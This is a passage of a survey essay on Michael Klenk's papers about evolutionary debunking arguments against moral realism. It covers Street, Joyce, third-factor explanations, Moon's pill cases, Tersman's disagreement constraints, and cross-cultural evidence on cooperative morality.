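# Michael Klenk on evolutionary debunking arguments and moral realism

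## Street's and Joyce's challenge, and what evolution adds to it (2006 to 2017)

Evolutionary debunking arguments belong to moral epistemology, the study of whether and how people come to know moral truths. According to these arguments, if evolution shaped our moral beliefs and moral truth does not depend on what anyone thinks, then we have no good reason to trust those beliefs. Michael Klenk has examined how such an argument could work in a series of papers since 2017. He is a philosopher who took his doctorate at Utrecht in 2018 and then moved to TU Delft. He finds most versions of the argument unconvincing, but he also doubts many of the replies from defenders of moral truth.

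### Moral truth, justification and defeat

Moral realism here means the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes and that we can know some of them. Klenk also calls it "moral objectivism". The philosopher Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, explains this independence with the example of Hitler. Whether Hitler was depraved depends partly on his own attitudes, since he would not have been depraved had he valued peace and human rights. But given what he did value, realists hold that he was depraved whatever we or he might think about it, now or after any amount of reflection. An antirealist can agree that a person may be wrong about a particular moral question, but denies that moral truth could be independent of the whole body of attitudes that people have or would have on reflection.

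Realists disagree about what moral facts are. Naturalists identify them with natural facts, much as we identify water with H2O, and allow that they cause things. Robust moral realists hold that moral properties are non-natural and cause nothing. On this view, the wrongness of a theft has no effect on anything, including our brains.

Debunkers mostly challenge the justification of moral beliefs, not their truth. A belief is justified when the believer has good enough grounds for thinking it true, and a defeater removes that justification. Some defeaters, called rebutters, are reasons to think the belief false. An undermining (or undercutting) defeater attacks the grounds for the belief and leaves open whether it is true. In his dissertation, *Survival of Defeat*, Klenk (2018) gives the example of a factory visitor who believes that the wedges on a conveyor belt are red because they look red.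 The foreman then mentions that a red lamp lights the belt. The wedges may still be red, but their looking red is no longer a good reason to believe it. Debunkers want to use evolutionary theory to undermine the justification of moral beliefs in the same way.

The example also shows how debunkers differ from radical sceptics, who ask how you know the external world exists at all and grant you no justified beliefs to start from. Debunkers accept that your moral beliefs start out justified, but say that you lose this justification when you learn something.

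### The evolutionary hypothesis

According to the leading hypothesis, as Klenk describes it, cooperation helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and moral thinking made them better at cooperating. A hunter who shares meat today has less to eat, but when his hunt fails tomorrow, someone else shares with him. Free-riders threaten this arrangement by taking meat and never giving any. People who have internalised norms free-ride less, so a capacity for moral judgement helps sustain cooperation. Evolution plausibly also influenced the content of some judgements, such as the urge to care for one's offspring and the aversion to sex with siblings.

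As early as 1871, Charles Darwin wrote that if humans grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

The evidence for the debunkers' evolutionary hypotheses is disputed. Isserow, in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, notes that debunkers have traditionally relied on a "how-possibly" story, an account of how our moral faculties might have arisen. Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, examine the hypotheses of the two leading debunkers, Street and Richard Joyce, and find reasons to doubt both. Street makes her argument conditional on the evolutionary facts being roughly as she speculates. Klenk grants the evolutionary hypothesis for the sake of argument, because he argues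 that it would not help the debunkers even if it were true.

### Street's dilemma

Street begins with judgements that people accept nearly everywhere: that you have reason to do what promotes your survival, that you owe more to your own children than to strangers, and that you should repay good treatment. She then considers the opposite of each. A creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to do something, or kinship as a reason to attack, would soon have no descendants, and such judgements are not among humanity's deepest convictions.

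On Street's account, natural selection shaped primitive, unreflective pulls, like the one that moves a bird to feed its chicks, rather than full moral judgements, which are not inherited genetically. These pulls later influenced the judgements of creatures who could talk and reflect. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males kill cubs that are not their own and whose females soon afterwards accept the killer as a mate, our considered moral judgements would presumably be different too.

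The realist must now explain how these selective pressures relate to the moral truth. If the realist says they are unrelated, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting wind and tide determine the course. The boat might land there, but only by a fluke that Street calls "astoundingly convenient to the realist". Realists could object that rational reflection lets us correct the values evolution gave us. Street replies that we reflect by testing some evaluative judgements against others, so if the whole original stock was contaminated, the judgements we use to correct it were contaminated too.

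Realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths, as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that competes with the "adaptive link" account. On that account, judging that you should help those who help you was adaptive because it got your ancestors to return favours, whether or not the judgement was true, much as a reflex is adaptive because it gets your hand away from a hot surface. Street thinks the adaptive link account is much better, because it posits less, is clearer, and better explains why we make these judgements and not others. Realists are therefore left with either scepticism or bad science, and Street concludes that we should reject realism. Antirealists avoid this dilemma because they hold that moral truth depends on our attitudes.

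### Joyce's pill

Joyce's book *The Evolution of Morality* appeared in the same year. Sinclair quotes its best-known passage in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. Joyce asks you to imagine that you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and then discover that somebody once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this. The discovery puts your belief "on the dubious list" without showing that it is false. Joyce thinks that evolution has acted like the pill, because our moral beliefs come from a process that is "entirely independent of their truth".

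One might object that evolution does not produce particular beliefs, and Joyce argues mainly that it gave us the capacity for moral thought. He therefore changes the example so that the pill gives you the concept of Napoleon, and things around you that have nothing to do with Napoleon trigger particular beliefs about him. Those beliefs seem no better justified than the ones the original pill caused. As Sinclair explains, Joyce does not think that an evolutionary history undermines every belief. Our capacity to judge where boulders are plausibly evolved in part because it tracked boulders, whereas Joyce thinks the moral capacity evolved only because of how it made people act.

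Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, reads both Street and Joyce as arguing that our moral beliefs lack justification if realism is true. That reading is fair but incomplete, because they use the result differently. Street treats it as an implausible consequence that counts against realism, and thinks ordinary moral belief can survive if we reject realism. Joyce concludes that our moral beliefs do lack justification. He is more cautious in *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals* (Joyce 2013), where he holds that the most promising debunking argument is a modest one that tries to shift the burden of proof.

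### Old wine in new bottles

Klenk (2017), in *Old Wine in New Bottles*, asks which part of Street's argument actually produces the doubt. He takes the side of her dilemma on which selection and moral truth have no relation, and lays it out like this:

- *Realism*: robust moral realism is true (a supposition, for the sake of argument).
- *Influence*: causal forces influenced all our moral beliefs.
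- *Mislead*: those forces have no systematic relation to the moral truth.
- *Doubt*: so we have sufficient reason to doubt all our moral beliefs.

The argument links these claims with the conditional that if *Realism*, *Influence* and *Mislead* are true, then so is *Doubt*. Rejecting realism because of *Doubt* requires the further premise that we should reject any theory that promises moral knowledge but also gives us reason to doubt every moral belief we have.

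The word "evolution" is deliberately absent from the list. Street says that some causal explanation of our values will do, "whether Darwinian or otherwise". In a passage that Klenk quotes in the dissertation, Joyce likewise calls the evolutionary perspective "strictly, dispensable"; a story about upbringing would serve as well, provided it nowhere implied that the beliefs were true. Klenk goes further than both and thinks the argument needs no causal history of any kind.

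His reason is that robust realists can accept *Influence* and *Mislead* and still maintain what Klenk labels *Correct*, the claim that at least some of our moral beliefs are likely to track moral properties. Tracking here means any systematic connection that is not an accident. Robust realists never said that wrongness causes the belief that something is wrong. They appeal instead to rational intuition, a kind of direct perception, a constitutive tie between moral properties and moral beliefs, or even revelation. Even a full and unflattering causal history of the belief would not rule out any of these proposals.

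This is fair, although it can look like cheating. The argument began by supposing that realism is true, and realism includes the claim that we can know some moral truths. A debunker who assumes that no such connection exists has assumed the conclusion. The debunker needs an argument against *Correct*, and Klenk thinks the only one available comes from the philosophy of mathematics.

Mathematical platonists believe that numbers are abstract objects that exist independently of our minds and cause nothing. In 1973 Paul Benacerraf asked how human beings could know anything about such objects. His challenge assumed that knowledge requires causal contact with the thing known, which platonists can deny. In 1989 Hartry Field dropped that assumption. He asks only for some explanation of why mathematicians' beliefs match the mathematical facts as well as they do, and holds that if such an explanation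 is impossible even in principle, this tends to undermine the beliefs, whatever else supports them. The Benacerraf-Field challenge to robust moral realism makes the same argument about moral properties instead of numbers. It has no premise about how humans evolved or otherwise came by their beliefs.

Klenk concludes that debunkers need this challenge, because without it *Correct* prevents them from reaching *Doubt*. He also concludes that once they have it, they don't need the rest of their argument. If nothing could connect our beliefs to moral properties, we already have sufficient reason to doubt those beliefs, and an account of selection pressures makes the realist's position no worse.

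He then checks this against the two usual readings of Street. On the probabilistic reading, there are so many possible moral belief systems that evolution is very unlikely to have given us the right one. But the number of possibilities matters only if nothing guides us among them. The odds look bad for the realist only if *Correct* is false, and the grounds for thinking it false are that moral properties are causally inert and independent of our minds. On the counterfactual reading, which Klenk takes from Justin Clarke-Doane, our moral beliefs are insensitive, meaning that we would have held them even if the moral truths had been very different. That too follows only if no non-causal link ties belief to truth. Both readings therefore depend on the nature of moral properties, and neither requires a premise about our past.

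### The drug and the thermometer

An anonymous referee raised a good objection to Klenk's argument. In the referee's example, Alf learns that he has swallowed a drug that makes his mathematical beliefs unreliable, and that mathematical objects are causally inert. Each discovery gives him a reason for doubt, and the drug surely adds to the doubt that the metaphysics raises. The referee asks why evolution should not add something in the same way.

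Klenk agrees about Alf, but replies that we were free to stipulate that the drug destroys Alf's reliability. Debunkers cannot stipulate that evolution destroyed ours, because that is the point in dispute. In his example, Bob believes that eating animals is wrong because the cover of Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* moved him. That sounds like a poor basis for a belief, but we should not count it against him if he also studied the book and came to a reliable view of the matter, as a realist who agrees with Singer would say he did. An unflattering origin can raise suspicion about a belief, but Klenk says that to justify the suspicion, one must first rule out that the person had some other access to the truth.

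That is a demanding standard, and Klenk's own factory example gives some reason to doubt it. The foreman does not rule out that you have some non-visual sense for redness, but you should still give up your belief about the wedges. Klenk could answer that nobody claims to have such a sense, whereas robust realists have long claimed non-causal access to moral truth. That is a fair answer, but much then depends on whether claiming such access helps realists before they have explained how it works. This is a question about the burden of proof, which is what Joyce had taken the debate to be about in 2013.

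Debunkers might also look for direct evidence of error instead of relying on the Benacerraf-Field challenge. In a second example from a referee, a car's thermometer reads +7 degrees when the temperature outside is −5, because the engine heats the sensor. A driver who discovers this should distrust the thermometer's later readings, and needs no theory about whether thermometers can in principle detect temperature. Perhaps we can likewise find that evolution has distorted a few moral beliefs and infer that we should distrust all our moral beliefs.

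But someone had to know that it was −5. Klenk points out that in the moral case, the corresponding knowledge would be moral knowledge. Suppose a xenophobe believes that all outsiders must be killed, and that this belief comes from an evolved tendency to divide people into in-group and out-group. To show that this tendency led the xenophobe astray, we need the premise that it is not the case that all outsiders must be killed. A global debunking argument, which targets every moral belief, defeats itself because it casts doubt on that premise too. A local argument, which targets only some moral beliefs, may keep the premise, but its conclusion covers only those beliefs, so it never reaches *Doubt*, however large the class. Klenk says the same of attempts to debunk all deontological beliefs, roughly those about duties that hold whatever the consequences.

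A debunker could assume the realist's moral beliefs for the sake of argument, as people do when they argue that a view refutes itself. This does not help much, because realists already know that people sometimes get morality wrong, and that is all we have evidence for if we measure a few errors against a large stock of moral beliefs that we otherwise accept.

Klenk suspects that causal claims add nothing even to local arguments. He writes that the influence of disgust on certain moral beliefs should not worry anyone by itself. It should worry us once we are convinced that beliefs of this kind are often false, but that is a moral premise, and it is enough to debunk the beliefs without the causal claim.

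### How far the result reaches

This argument assumes that moral properties cause nothing, so it applies only to robust moral realism. Naturalists think that moral facts do cause things, so they should expect the causal history of our moral beliefs to show a connection to the truth. If the adaptive link account beats the tracking account, they lose an explanation that they may have been counting on, and so biology matters to the case against them. Street means her dilemma to apply to those naturalists who count as realists by her definition, but Klenk leaves them aside. He is also impatient with attempts to answer Street on scientific grounds, such as *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015), which defends the tracking relation against the main objections to it. Klenk says that no causal explanation can settle whether *Correct* is true. That is a good answer on behalf of robust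 realists, but realists who believe in moral causes have good reason to want Artiga to succeed.

In his dissertation, Klenk says his argument extends to moral objectivism more generally, including the metaphysically "relaxed" views of T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit. This seems right for any view that gives moral facts no causal role, but doubtful for other objectivist views.

Before Klenk suspected that evolution adds little to the challenge to moral realism, Skarsaune (2011) had concluded in *Darwin and moral realism* that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the epistemic worries realists already had. Skarsaune argued for this differently, starting by assuming that a certain normative claim is true and then that it is false.

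McKay (2023) challenges this escape route in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*. The paper's target is William FitzPatrick, who holds that careful reflection lets us grasp moral truths whatever evolution did to our instincts, but its argument also bears on *Correct*. McKay argues that to reflect on whether an act is wrong, you need some prior notion of what makes acts wrong. That notion ultimately comes from moral concepts, and inclinations to apply them, that people have before they reflect and that evolution shaped. McKay compares someone reflecting this way to a scientist who receives bad data from incompetent assistants and can't make the data good by thinking carefully about them.

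McKay thinks realists would be worse off if they built instead on moral beliefs with no survival value, such as the belief that all people have equal worth. Selection is what sorts accurate faculties from inaccurate ones, so there is even less reason to think an intuition is accurate if selection did not shape it. Crediting culture with our moral intuitions does not help either, since cultures pass on the ideas that spread well, and ideas can spread well for reasons unrelated to moral truth.

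If McKay is right, biology shows that rational reflection, one of the realist's supposedly independent routes to moral truth, was never independent, which Klenk says biology cannot show. Klenk's question still arises, though, because a robust realist may say that evolution gave us an inclination to value our children and that we also see, by intuition, that our children matter. To rule this out, McKay has to hold that nothing except selection is likely to have produced accurate starting points, which comes close to Field's demand for an explanation. McKay denies making any such general demand, and says that realists need an alternative explanation only because evolution has already given them a defeater. As a theist, McKay accepts one way out of the argument, which is that God may have coordinated evolution with the moral truth.

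The two ways of stating the challenge differ most clearly over mathematics. If the challenge rests entirely on Field's demand, robust moral realists are in the same position as anyone who believes in abstract numbers, which may reassure them. McKay thinks that evolution separates the two cases. Primates who are bad at mathematics die sooner, so selection favours true beliefs about quantities, whereas it favours useful moral beliefs whether or not they are true. If so, evolution adds something to Field's demand. But it is less clear that the contrast holds for numbers as platonists conceive of them. A primate who counts two lions when there are three may be killed by the third, but abstract objects play no part in its death.

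## Whether realists may answer by assuming a moral truth (2017 to 2018)

The reliability challenge applies Field's demand to morality. It requires realists to explain why our moral beliefs are true more often than chance would predict. Many realists think they can do this if they may assume at least one moral truth. Klenk's exchange with the philosopher Andrew Moon is about whether they may make that assumption.

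### Survival as a third factor

The best-known attempt comes from David Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*. He thinks the strongest form of the challenge is to explain a correlation between our normative beliefs and independent normative truths. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) sets out his reasoning. Traditionally, a correlation between two sets of facts is explained by saying that one set constitutes or causes the other. Robust realists can't explain the correlation between moral beliefs and moral truths in either way. But a correlation can also be explained by something else that accounts for both sets of facts. For example, ice-cream sales and sunburn rise together because sunny weather causes both.

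Enoch's explanation starts from the claim that survival is at least somewhat good. Like Street, he accepts that natural selection made our ancestors value what helped them survive. If survival is good, then much of what they came to value was good too. Our moral beliefs therefore tend to be true, although no moral fact ever influenced anyone. Enoch calls this a pre-established harmony.

Philosophers call such an account a third-factor explanation, and they call its moral claim, which links a natural fact to a moral one, a bridge principle. Enoch's bridge principle is about survival, and Skarsaune's is about pleasure. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, illustrate the reasoning with the belief that it is good to feed your children. On this reasoning, feeding them is good because it keeps them alive and survival is good. You believe it is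 good because parents who believe this feed their children, who then live to have children of their own. Neither the truth of the belief nor your holding it is an accident, so your belief could not easily have been false.

### Does this beg the question?

Enoch relies on a moral belief when the reliability of all moral beliefs is in doubt. This is like checking whether a watch is right by looking at that same watch. Street and others therefore object that third-factor explanations beg the question.

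Realists answer that everybody has to reason this way. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* (Klenk 2017) gives the example of someone who wonders whether their mathematical beliefs are reliable. They might calculate the 42nd decimal of pi and compare the result with the answer they believe is right, 9. Nobody can check mathematics without using some mathematics. If the complaint works against Enoch, it seems to work against mathematics and science too, which most debunkers do not want to challenge.

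Korman and Locke reject third-factor explanations, but they side with the realists on this point. They consider what "begging the question" might mean. If it means relying on a claim your opponent disputes, forbidding it would let one encounter with "an unruly philosophy major" leave you without any justified beliefs. If it means trusting a source without independent evidence of its reliability, avoiding it would require evidence for the source of that evidence too, and so on forever. A ban on reasoning from some beliefs to the good standing of those same beliefs would lead to scepticism about nearly everything. Korman and Locke think we may trust perception, memory and moral intuition by default, until we acquire a defeater. Whether realists may appeal to the bridge principle therefore depends on whether they already have a defeater when they do so.

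### Moon's pill

In *Debunking Morality* (2016), Moon defended realists against the charge of begging the question. He borrowed from the debate about Alvin Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism, according to which people who think evolution produced our minds without divine help have reason to doubt every belief those minds produce.

Suppose a pill called XX destroys the cognitive reliability of 95% of the people who take it. If you take it knowing this, you have a reason to doubt your thinking in general, and more thinking won't remove that reason. But suppose that before you took the pill, a scientist you knew to be trustworthy told you that you were among the 5% who are immune, and you took it with this in mind. Moon says it would be "very odd" to think that the pill now gives you a reason for doubt, even though your belief that you are immune comes from the same mind that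 the pill threatens.

Moon calls such a belief a defeater-deflector, because it prevents you from getting a defeater in the first place. The realist's belief that survival is good may work this way, though Moon doesn't claim that it does. He contrasts the case with one in which you eat a pill and a friend tells you only afterwards that it ruins most people's colour vision. You are in a room of plastic bowls and painted walls, where nothing has a standard colour to check against, so your belief that the wall is red can't protect your colour vision from doubt. Moon says he does not know which of these situations the realist is in, and suspects that realists may have no deflector.

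### Anton and Bert

Klenk first answers that Moon's reply doesn't work even for the pill, unless we accept a view about defeaters that Moon never argues for. Cognition includes memory, so someone who has taken XX should wonder whether the pill produced their memory of the scientist. They should also doubt the scientist's testimony if they heard it after taking the pill. They therefore need to know that they learned of their immunity before taking it. But Klenk says that people can't tell when they acquired a belief just by inspecting it. People also have a strong motive to think that a belief like this one is old, and recalling memories tends to corrupt them.

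Klenk then imagines two users of the pill. Anton is immune, and he remembers being told so a week before he took it. Bert is not immune and was never told that he was, but he has an equally vivid memory of such a conversation. Neither man can tell by introspection which situation he is in. To say that Anton has a deflector and Bert does not, we have to appeal to Anton's actual immunity. This means accepting externalism about defeaters, the view that whether you have a defeater can depend on facts you cannot access. Moon writes as if internalism were true. He discusses whether you must have the scientist's words consciously in mind or need only be able to recall them, which matters only if defeaters have to be accessible to the thinker.

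This is a good argument against treating Anton and Bert differently, but an internalist could treat them alike by saying that both may trust their memories. Internalists often say that the victim of a perfect deception has justified beliefs and is merely unlucky. Klenk needs the stronger claim that neither man may trust his memory. His reason is that the drug is so destructive that those who have taken it should let others decide which of their beliefs to trust.

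That seems to depend on how often the pill produces this false memory. Suppose 100 people take it, the five who are immune all remember the scientist, and only one of the other 95 has the false memory. Then five of the six people with the memory are immune, so having it looks like fairly good evidence of immunity. But they would have to work this out with minds that the pill may have ruined, so Klenk's worry remains.

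Externalism would also help realists less than they might hope. Klenk notes that it lets an observer say that Anton has a deflector, but leaves it doubtful whether Anton may say so himself. On moral questions, we are all in Anton's or Bert's position, not the observer's.

### Why morality is not like the pill

In his other answer, Klenk accepts Moon's verdict about XX but denies that it carries over to morality. The immune person relies on a scientist whose own mind works properly. Similarly, if you eat a miracle berry, which makes sour food taste sweet, a friend who hasn't eaten one can still tell you whether a white powder is sugar or dried lemon juice. But the reliability challenge concerns everyone's moral faculty, so there is no unaffected person to ask. Realists might appeal to moral experts, but they would then have to explain why the experts are reliable.

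The pill also takes effect at a particular time, so beliefs formed before then may be safe. If you sign a contract and get drunk, it matters which you did first. But evolution didn't start to affect your moral faculty at any particular moment, and if the problem is that moral facts cause nothing, it has no beginning. A realist could object that they already believed survival was good when they first heard about the evolution of morality. Moon's colour pill case shows why this doesn't help. The diner believed that the wall was red before hearing about the pill but after eating it, so having the belief before hearing about the pill doesn't make it safe.

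A source of information that the challenge doesn't affect would help. Suppose the friend had told you before dinner that you were immune to the colour pill. You could then trust your colour vision on the basis of that memory, because the pill doesn't affect memory. Likewise, someone who got all their beliefs about witches from the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a witch-hunting manual of 1486, could ask a historian. Klenk therefore thinks Moon has the comparison backwards, and that realists would be better off facing a defeater for one faculty, like the colour pill, than one for all of them, like XX. But they would need a source that shows that moral judgement is reliable without depending on moral judgement.

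Klenk thinks evolutionary theory can't be that source for morality, though some philosophers argue that it can justify trust in perception and logic, because true beliefs about such things kept our ancestors alive. It would be odd for robust realists even to try this argument for morality, since they hold that moral facts played no part in human evolution. More importantly, he agrees with Street that moral beliefs were useful because of how they made people act, whether or not they were true.

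Klenk says the same about the belief that morality is objective. The belief may be useful, but it would be just as useful if it were false. Someone who thinks that cheating is always wrong may cheat less, and so do better in life, than someone who only worries about getting caught. The hero of Albert Camus's *The Stranger*, who thinks that value is only ever contingent, is guillotined before he can have children. But there is little evidence that belief in objective morality makes people cooperate, and concern for reputation seems to predict their behaviour better.

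I think that last argument succeeds, but what it proves depends on an assumption Klenk states at the start, that the reliability challenge threatens moral beliefs in the way the pills threaten other beliefs. We have no independent way to confirm that perception as a whole, or logic, is reliable, and we still rely on both. The lack of an independent check is a problem only if we already have some reason for suspicion.

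### The cost of the realist's concession

Korman and Locke, who cite Moon but not Klenk, identify that reason. Realists who offer a third-factor explanation concede that moral facts neither explain our moral beliefs nor result from them. Korman and Locke think this concession is itself a defeater. If so, realists lose their justification for believing the bridge principle before they can use it.

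In their main example, some Martians convince Jack of their superior intellect and tell him that protons cause certain streaks in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. The Martians have done no physics. They chose protons because a law of Martian psychology makes them like the sound of the word. After learning this, Jack could still reason that protons do cause the streaks, that the laws of nature guarantee it, and that he was bound to believe it, so his belief could not easily have been false. Yet he should obviously give the belief up. The realist's reasoning about feeding children likewise relies on a belief whose connection to the facts the realist has already given up.

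Realists can point out that nothing explains both Jack's belief and the behaviour of protons, whereas the fact that food keeps children alive helps to explain both why feeding them is good and why we think so. Korman and Locke reply with a variation in which Jack hears from a good source that someone has just fired a proton through the chamber, and infers that there is a streak. The proton explains both the streak and his belief in it, but he still shouldn't hold the belief. This is less convincing than the original case, because the fault seems to lie in the Martian premise from which he infers the streak. In a later paper Korman and Locke again reject the view that a shared explanation is enough, and *Third-Factor Explanations in Epistemological Explanationism* (2024) defends that view against them.

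Even if a shared explanation is enough, Enoch may not have one for basic moral principles, where he most needs it. An argument published in 2023 accepts that standard and applies it to these principles. A natural fact helps to explain why feeding children is good, but only given that survival is good. If moral properties are non-natural and the goodness of survival is a basic moral truth, it is hard to see what natural fact could explain it. The realist would then have to suspend belief in the bridge principle that survival is good, and would lose the explanation of the belief about feeding children. This is a more serious problem for Enoch than the charge of begging the question, and it doesn't depend on any comparison with drugs. Bhogal (2023) also tries to avoid third-factor explanations, by defining a sense in which the match between moral beliefs and moral truths is a coincidence.

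### Tersman's constraints

In *Third factor explanations and disagreement in metaethics* (2018), Klenk instead grants for the sake of argument that realists may assume a bridge principle, and asks whether moral disagreement limits which ones they may assume. He rejects one objection to third-factor explanations, which is compatible with his answer to Moon, where he rejected one defence of them.

The objection comes from Folke Tersman, who proposed three constraints in 2017, of which Klenk discusses two. The first is that the beliefs whose reliability the realist wants to establish must support the bridge principle and be "sufficiently varied and rich", not just platitudes that everyone accepts. The second applies when people disagree about beliefs that the third factor explains. Suppose evolution gave us both a sweet tooth, and you conclude that eating sweets is permissible while I conclude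 that it is not. The realist must be able to say where one of us went wrong. If neither of us has reasoned badly, lacked imagination or misunderstood the other's words, our disagreement is what Tersman calls radical, and it casts doubt on the bridge principle. Tersman assumes that radical disagreement about a belief should make people less confident of it, and Klenk grants this.

Klenk argues that nobody could violate the constraint about support. Beliefs that jointly support a principle must be consistent with one another, and people who all accept the same consistent set of claims can't disagree about the claims in it. Rival sets, such as a utilitarian one and a deontological one, may both support the bridge principle. If they overlap, the realist can defend the overlap. If they don't, and we have no legitimate way to choose between them, then our moral beliefs are unjustified even without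 debunking arguments, which are therefore superfluous. Since realists and debunkers both treat debunking as an additional threat, Klenk thinks we may assume that we can choose legitimately.

This lets realists win too easily. Tersman is worried about people who reject some of the realist's beliefs, and those people still disagree after the realist has picked a set that leaves their views out. The xenophobe from Klenk's earlier paper could also assemble a consistent set of beliefs to support the bridge principle that the dominance of one's own group is good. Klenk would say that the set may contain only beliefs that are justified to begin with, which may exclude the xenophobe's. But radical disagreement is supposed to remove that initial justification. Debunkers grant that our moral beliefs start out justified, but not that they stay justified whatever we learn about who disagrees.

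Klenk's argument also assumes that justification is monotonic, meaning that further information never removes a belief's existing support. This is true of deductive proof, but a visitor who believes that the objects on a conveyor belt are red because they look red loses support for that belief on learning that a red lamp lights the belt. Klenk says that when support is inductive, any information that would undermine it should have been in the set of information from the start. But then realists can't tell whether their set is complete until they have looked at the disagreement, as Tersman wanted them to.

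Klenk considers a way to rescue Tersman's objection using higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well you judge a question rather than about the question itself. If people who seem as competent as you disagree with you about morality, perhaps you should set aside your moral reasons for the bridge principle and ask how likely you were to pick the right one. Klenk replies that this changes the subject, because the debunker's challenge grants that some moral beliefs are in good standing, while doubting every moral belief in this way amounts to general moral scepticism. That is a reasonable reply to someone who doubts all moral beliefs, but Tersman only needs doubt about the bridge principle, which doesn't require general scepticism.

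Realists are not entirely free to choose which moral beliefs to defend. Klenk accepts that they can't retreat to a few basic ones, such as that you ought to take the means to your ends, because a realism that vindicated so little would hardly be interesting. He adds that philosophers have paid little attention to which beliefs realists need to defend. The more beliefs realists include, the more people will reject some of them.

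### Disagreement that realists can ignore

Klenk responds to the demand for a theory of error by saying that realists need not defend every belief that the third factor causes. In polar regions, killing elderly relatives may once have helped the rest of a family survive, and people there may have come to approve of it for that reason. A realist who appeals to the goodness of survival need not defend this approval. Conversely, a realist may want to defend a belief about abortion that the third factor did not cause. A reliable process can still produce some false beliefs, and Klenk thinks the bridge principle will help to identify them.

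He is right that a few conflicts of this kind would do no harm, but the amount of disagreement does matter. If the same evolutionary pressures lead half of us to believe something and the other half to deny it, they lead half of us into error on that question. If this happened on many questions, we would have evidence that the process is unreliable, even if the realist did not want to defend the false beliefs.

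Klenk's remaining reply is that there may be very little moral disagreement of the relevant kind. He cites a study of 60 societies, all of which approved of the kinds of cooperative behaviour it examined, and suggests that realists could build a bridge principle on this common ground. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias had suggested that Northerners and Southerners in the United States might still disagree about violence and honour under ideal conditions for discussion, but they admitted that one case is not much to generalise from. Klenk adds that some apparent moral disagreements may really be about non-moral facts, and he calls his own argument partly speculative.

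This reply does more to answer Tersman's worry than the other two, because it doesn't depend on how realists draw up their list. But people who agree that it is good to help relatives and return favours may still disagree about what to do when the two conflict, or how much they owe to strangers. If realists include only the points of agreement, their set may consist of the platitudes that Tersman ruled out. If they also include answers to the harder questions, a study of what all societies approve of no longer shows that people agree on the whole set.

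## Disagreement with people who might have evolved differently (2018 to 2021)

Tersman used actual moral disagreement to limit third-factor explanations. The philosophers Tomas Bogardus and Andreas Mogensen give disagreement a bigger role. They think evolution matters because we would have held moral beliefs that conflict with our actual ones if our species had evolved differently, and this possible conflict takes away our justification. In *Evolution and Moral Disagreement*, Klenk (2018) calls this the disagreement view and argues that it fails.

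Bogardus says that our species might easily have evolved elsewhere and used our present method to form moral beliefs that we would call false. Those people would have evidence of the same type and quality as ours. Mogensen imagines a distantly related species that evolved moral thought, with intuitions suited to its own form of life. Mogensen thinks its evidence would differ from ours, but that our dispute with it would come down to a bare clash of intuitions, with no reason to favour our side. No such creatures exist to argue with us, but that is arbitrary and should not reassure us.

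Both arguments assume conciliationism, the view that if someone as well placed as you disagrees with you, and you have no independent evidence, you should become less confident or suspend judgement. Its opponents think you may remain as confident as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that able philosophers disagree about conciliationism too, so it may require its own supporters to give it up. Klenk grants conciliationism, as he did in answering Tersman, and also grants that merely possible disagreement can matter.

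### Why only peers count

If every possible disagreement mattered, nobody could be justified in believing anything. Suppose two experts disagree about a claim and then find independent evidence that would settle it. A third expert who rejects that evidence might easily have existed, so the first two would have to suspend judgement about it and look for further support for the evidence. A fourth possible expert might reject that support, and so on forever.

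Klenk therefore says that possible dissenters count only if they are epistemic peers. In a narrow sense, which he thinks suits Bogardus, peers have equal evidence and are equally good at using it. In a broad sense, which suits Mogensen, peers are equally likely to be right. Klenk claims only that counting just peers would partly block the regress, and he is right to be cautious, since one can imagine endlessly many peers too.

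He then poses a dilemma. People who had evolved only slightly differently would agree with us about basic moral matters, while people who had evolved very differently would disagree with us but wouldn't be our peers.

### Nearby scenarios and the 60 societies

Klenk counts a scenario as nearby if its people resemble some society that anthropologists have described. He says realists need to defend only some platitudes, not everything such people believe, which will include prejudices and moralised food taboos. He takes three examples of these platitudes from the realist literature: survival is at least somewhat good, pain is usually bad, and we have rights because we are reflective beings. Each applies a very general moral concept to something that plausibly mattered in our evolution. Klenk thinks every known society accepts such platitudes, so people in nearby scenarios would accept them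 too. They would disagree with us only about how to apply more specific concepts, which describe as well as evaluate.

His main evidence comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, in which the anthropologists Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory to derive seven kinds of behaviour that people everywhere should consider good if the theory is right: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting prior possession.

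They searched an archive of ethnographies for passages about morality in 60 societies from six regions. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of material, and a trained ethnographer with a working knowledge of the language had lived there for over a year. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the authors coded every paragraph, and a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, coded the 1,426 that seemed relevant. The coders' agreement was initially moderate overall but poor for dividing resources, because the third coder had counted sharing of any kind. They discussed their differences until they agreed on every paragraph.

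They recorded 962 observations of people judging one of the seven behaviours good or bad, and 961 of these judgements were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk, in the Pacific, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated. They found seven other paragraphs in which the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

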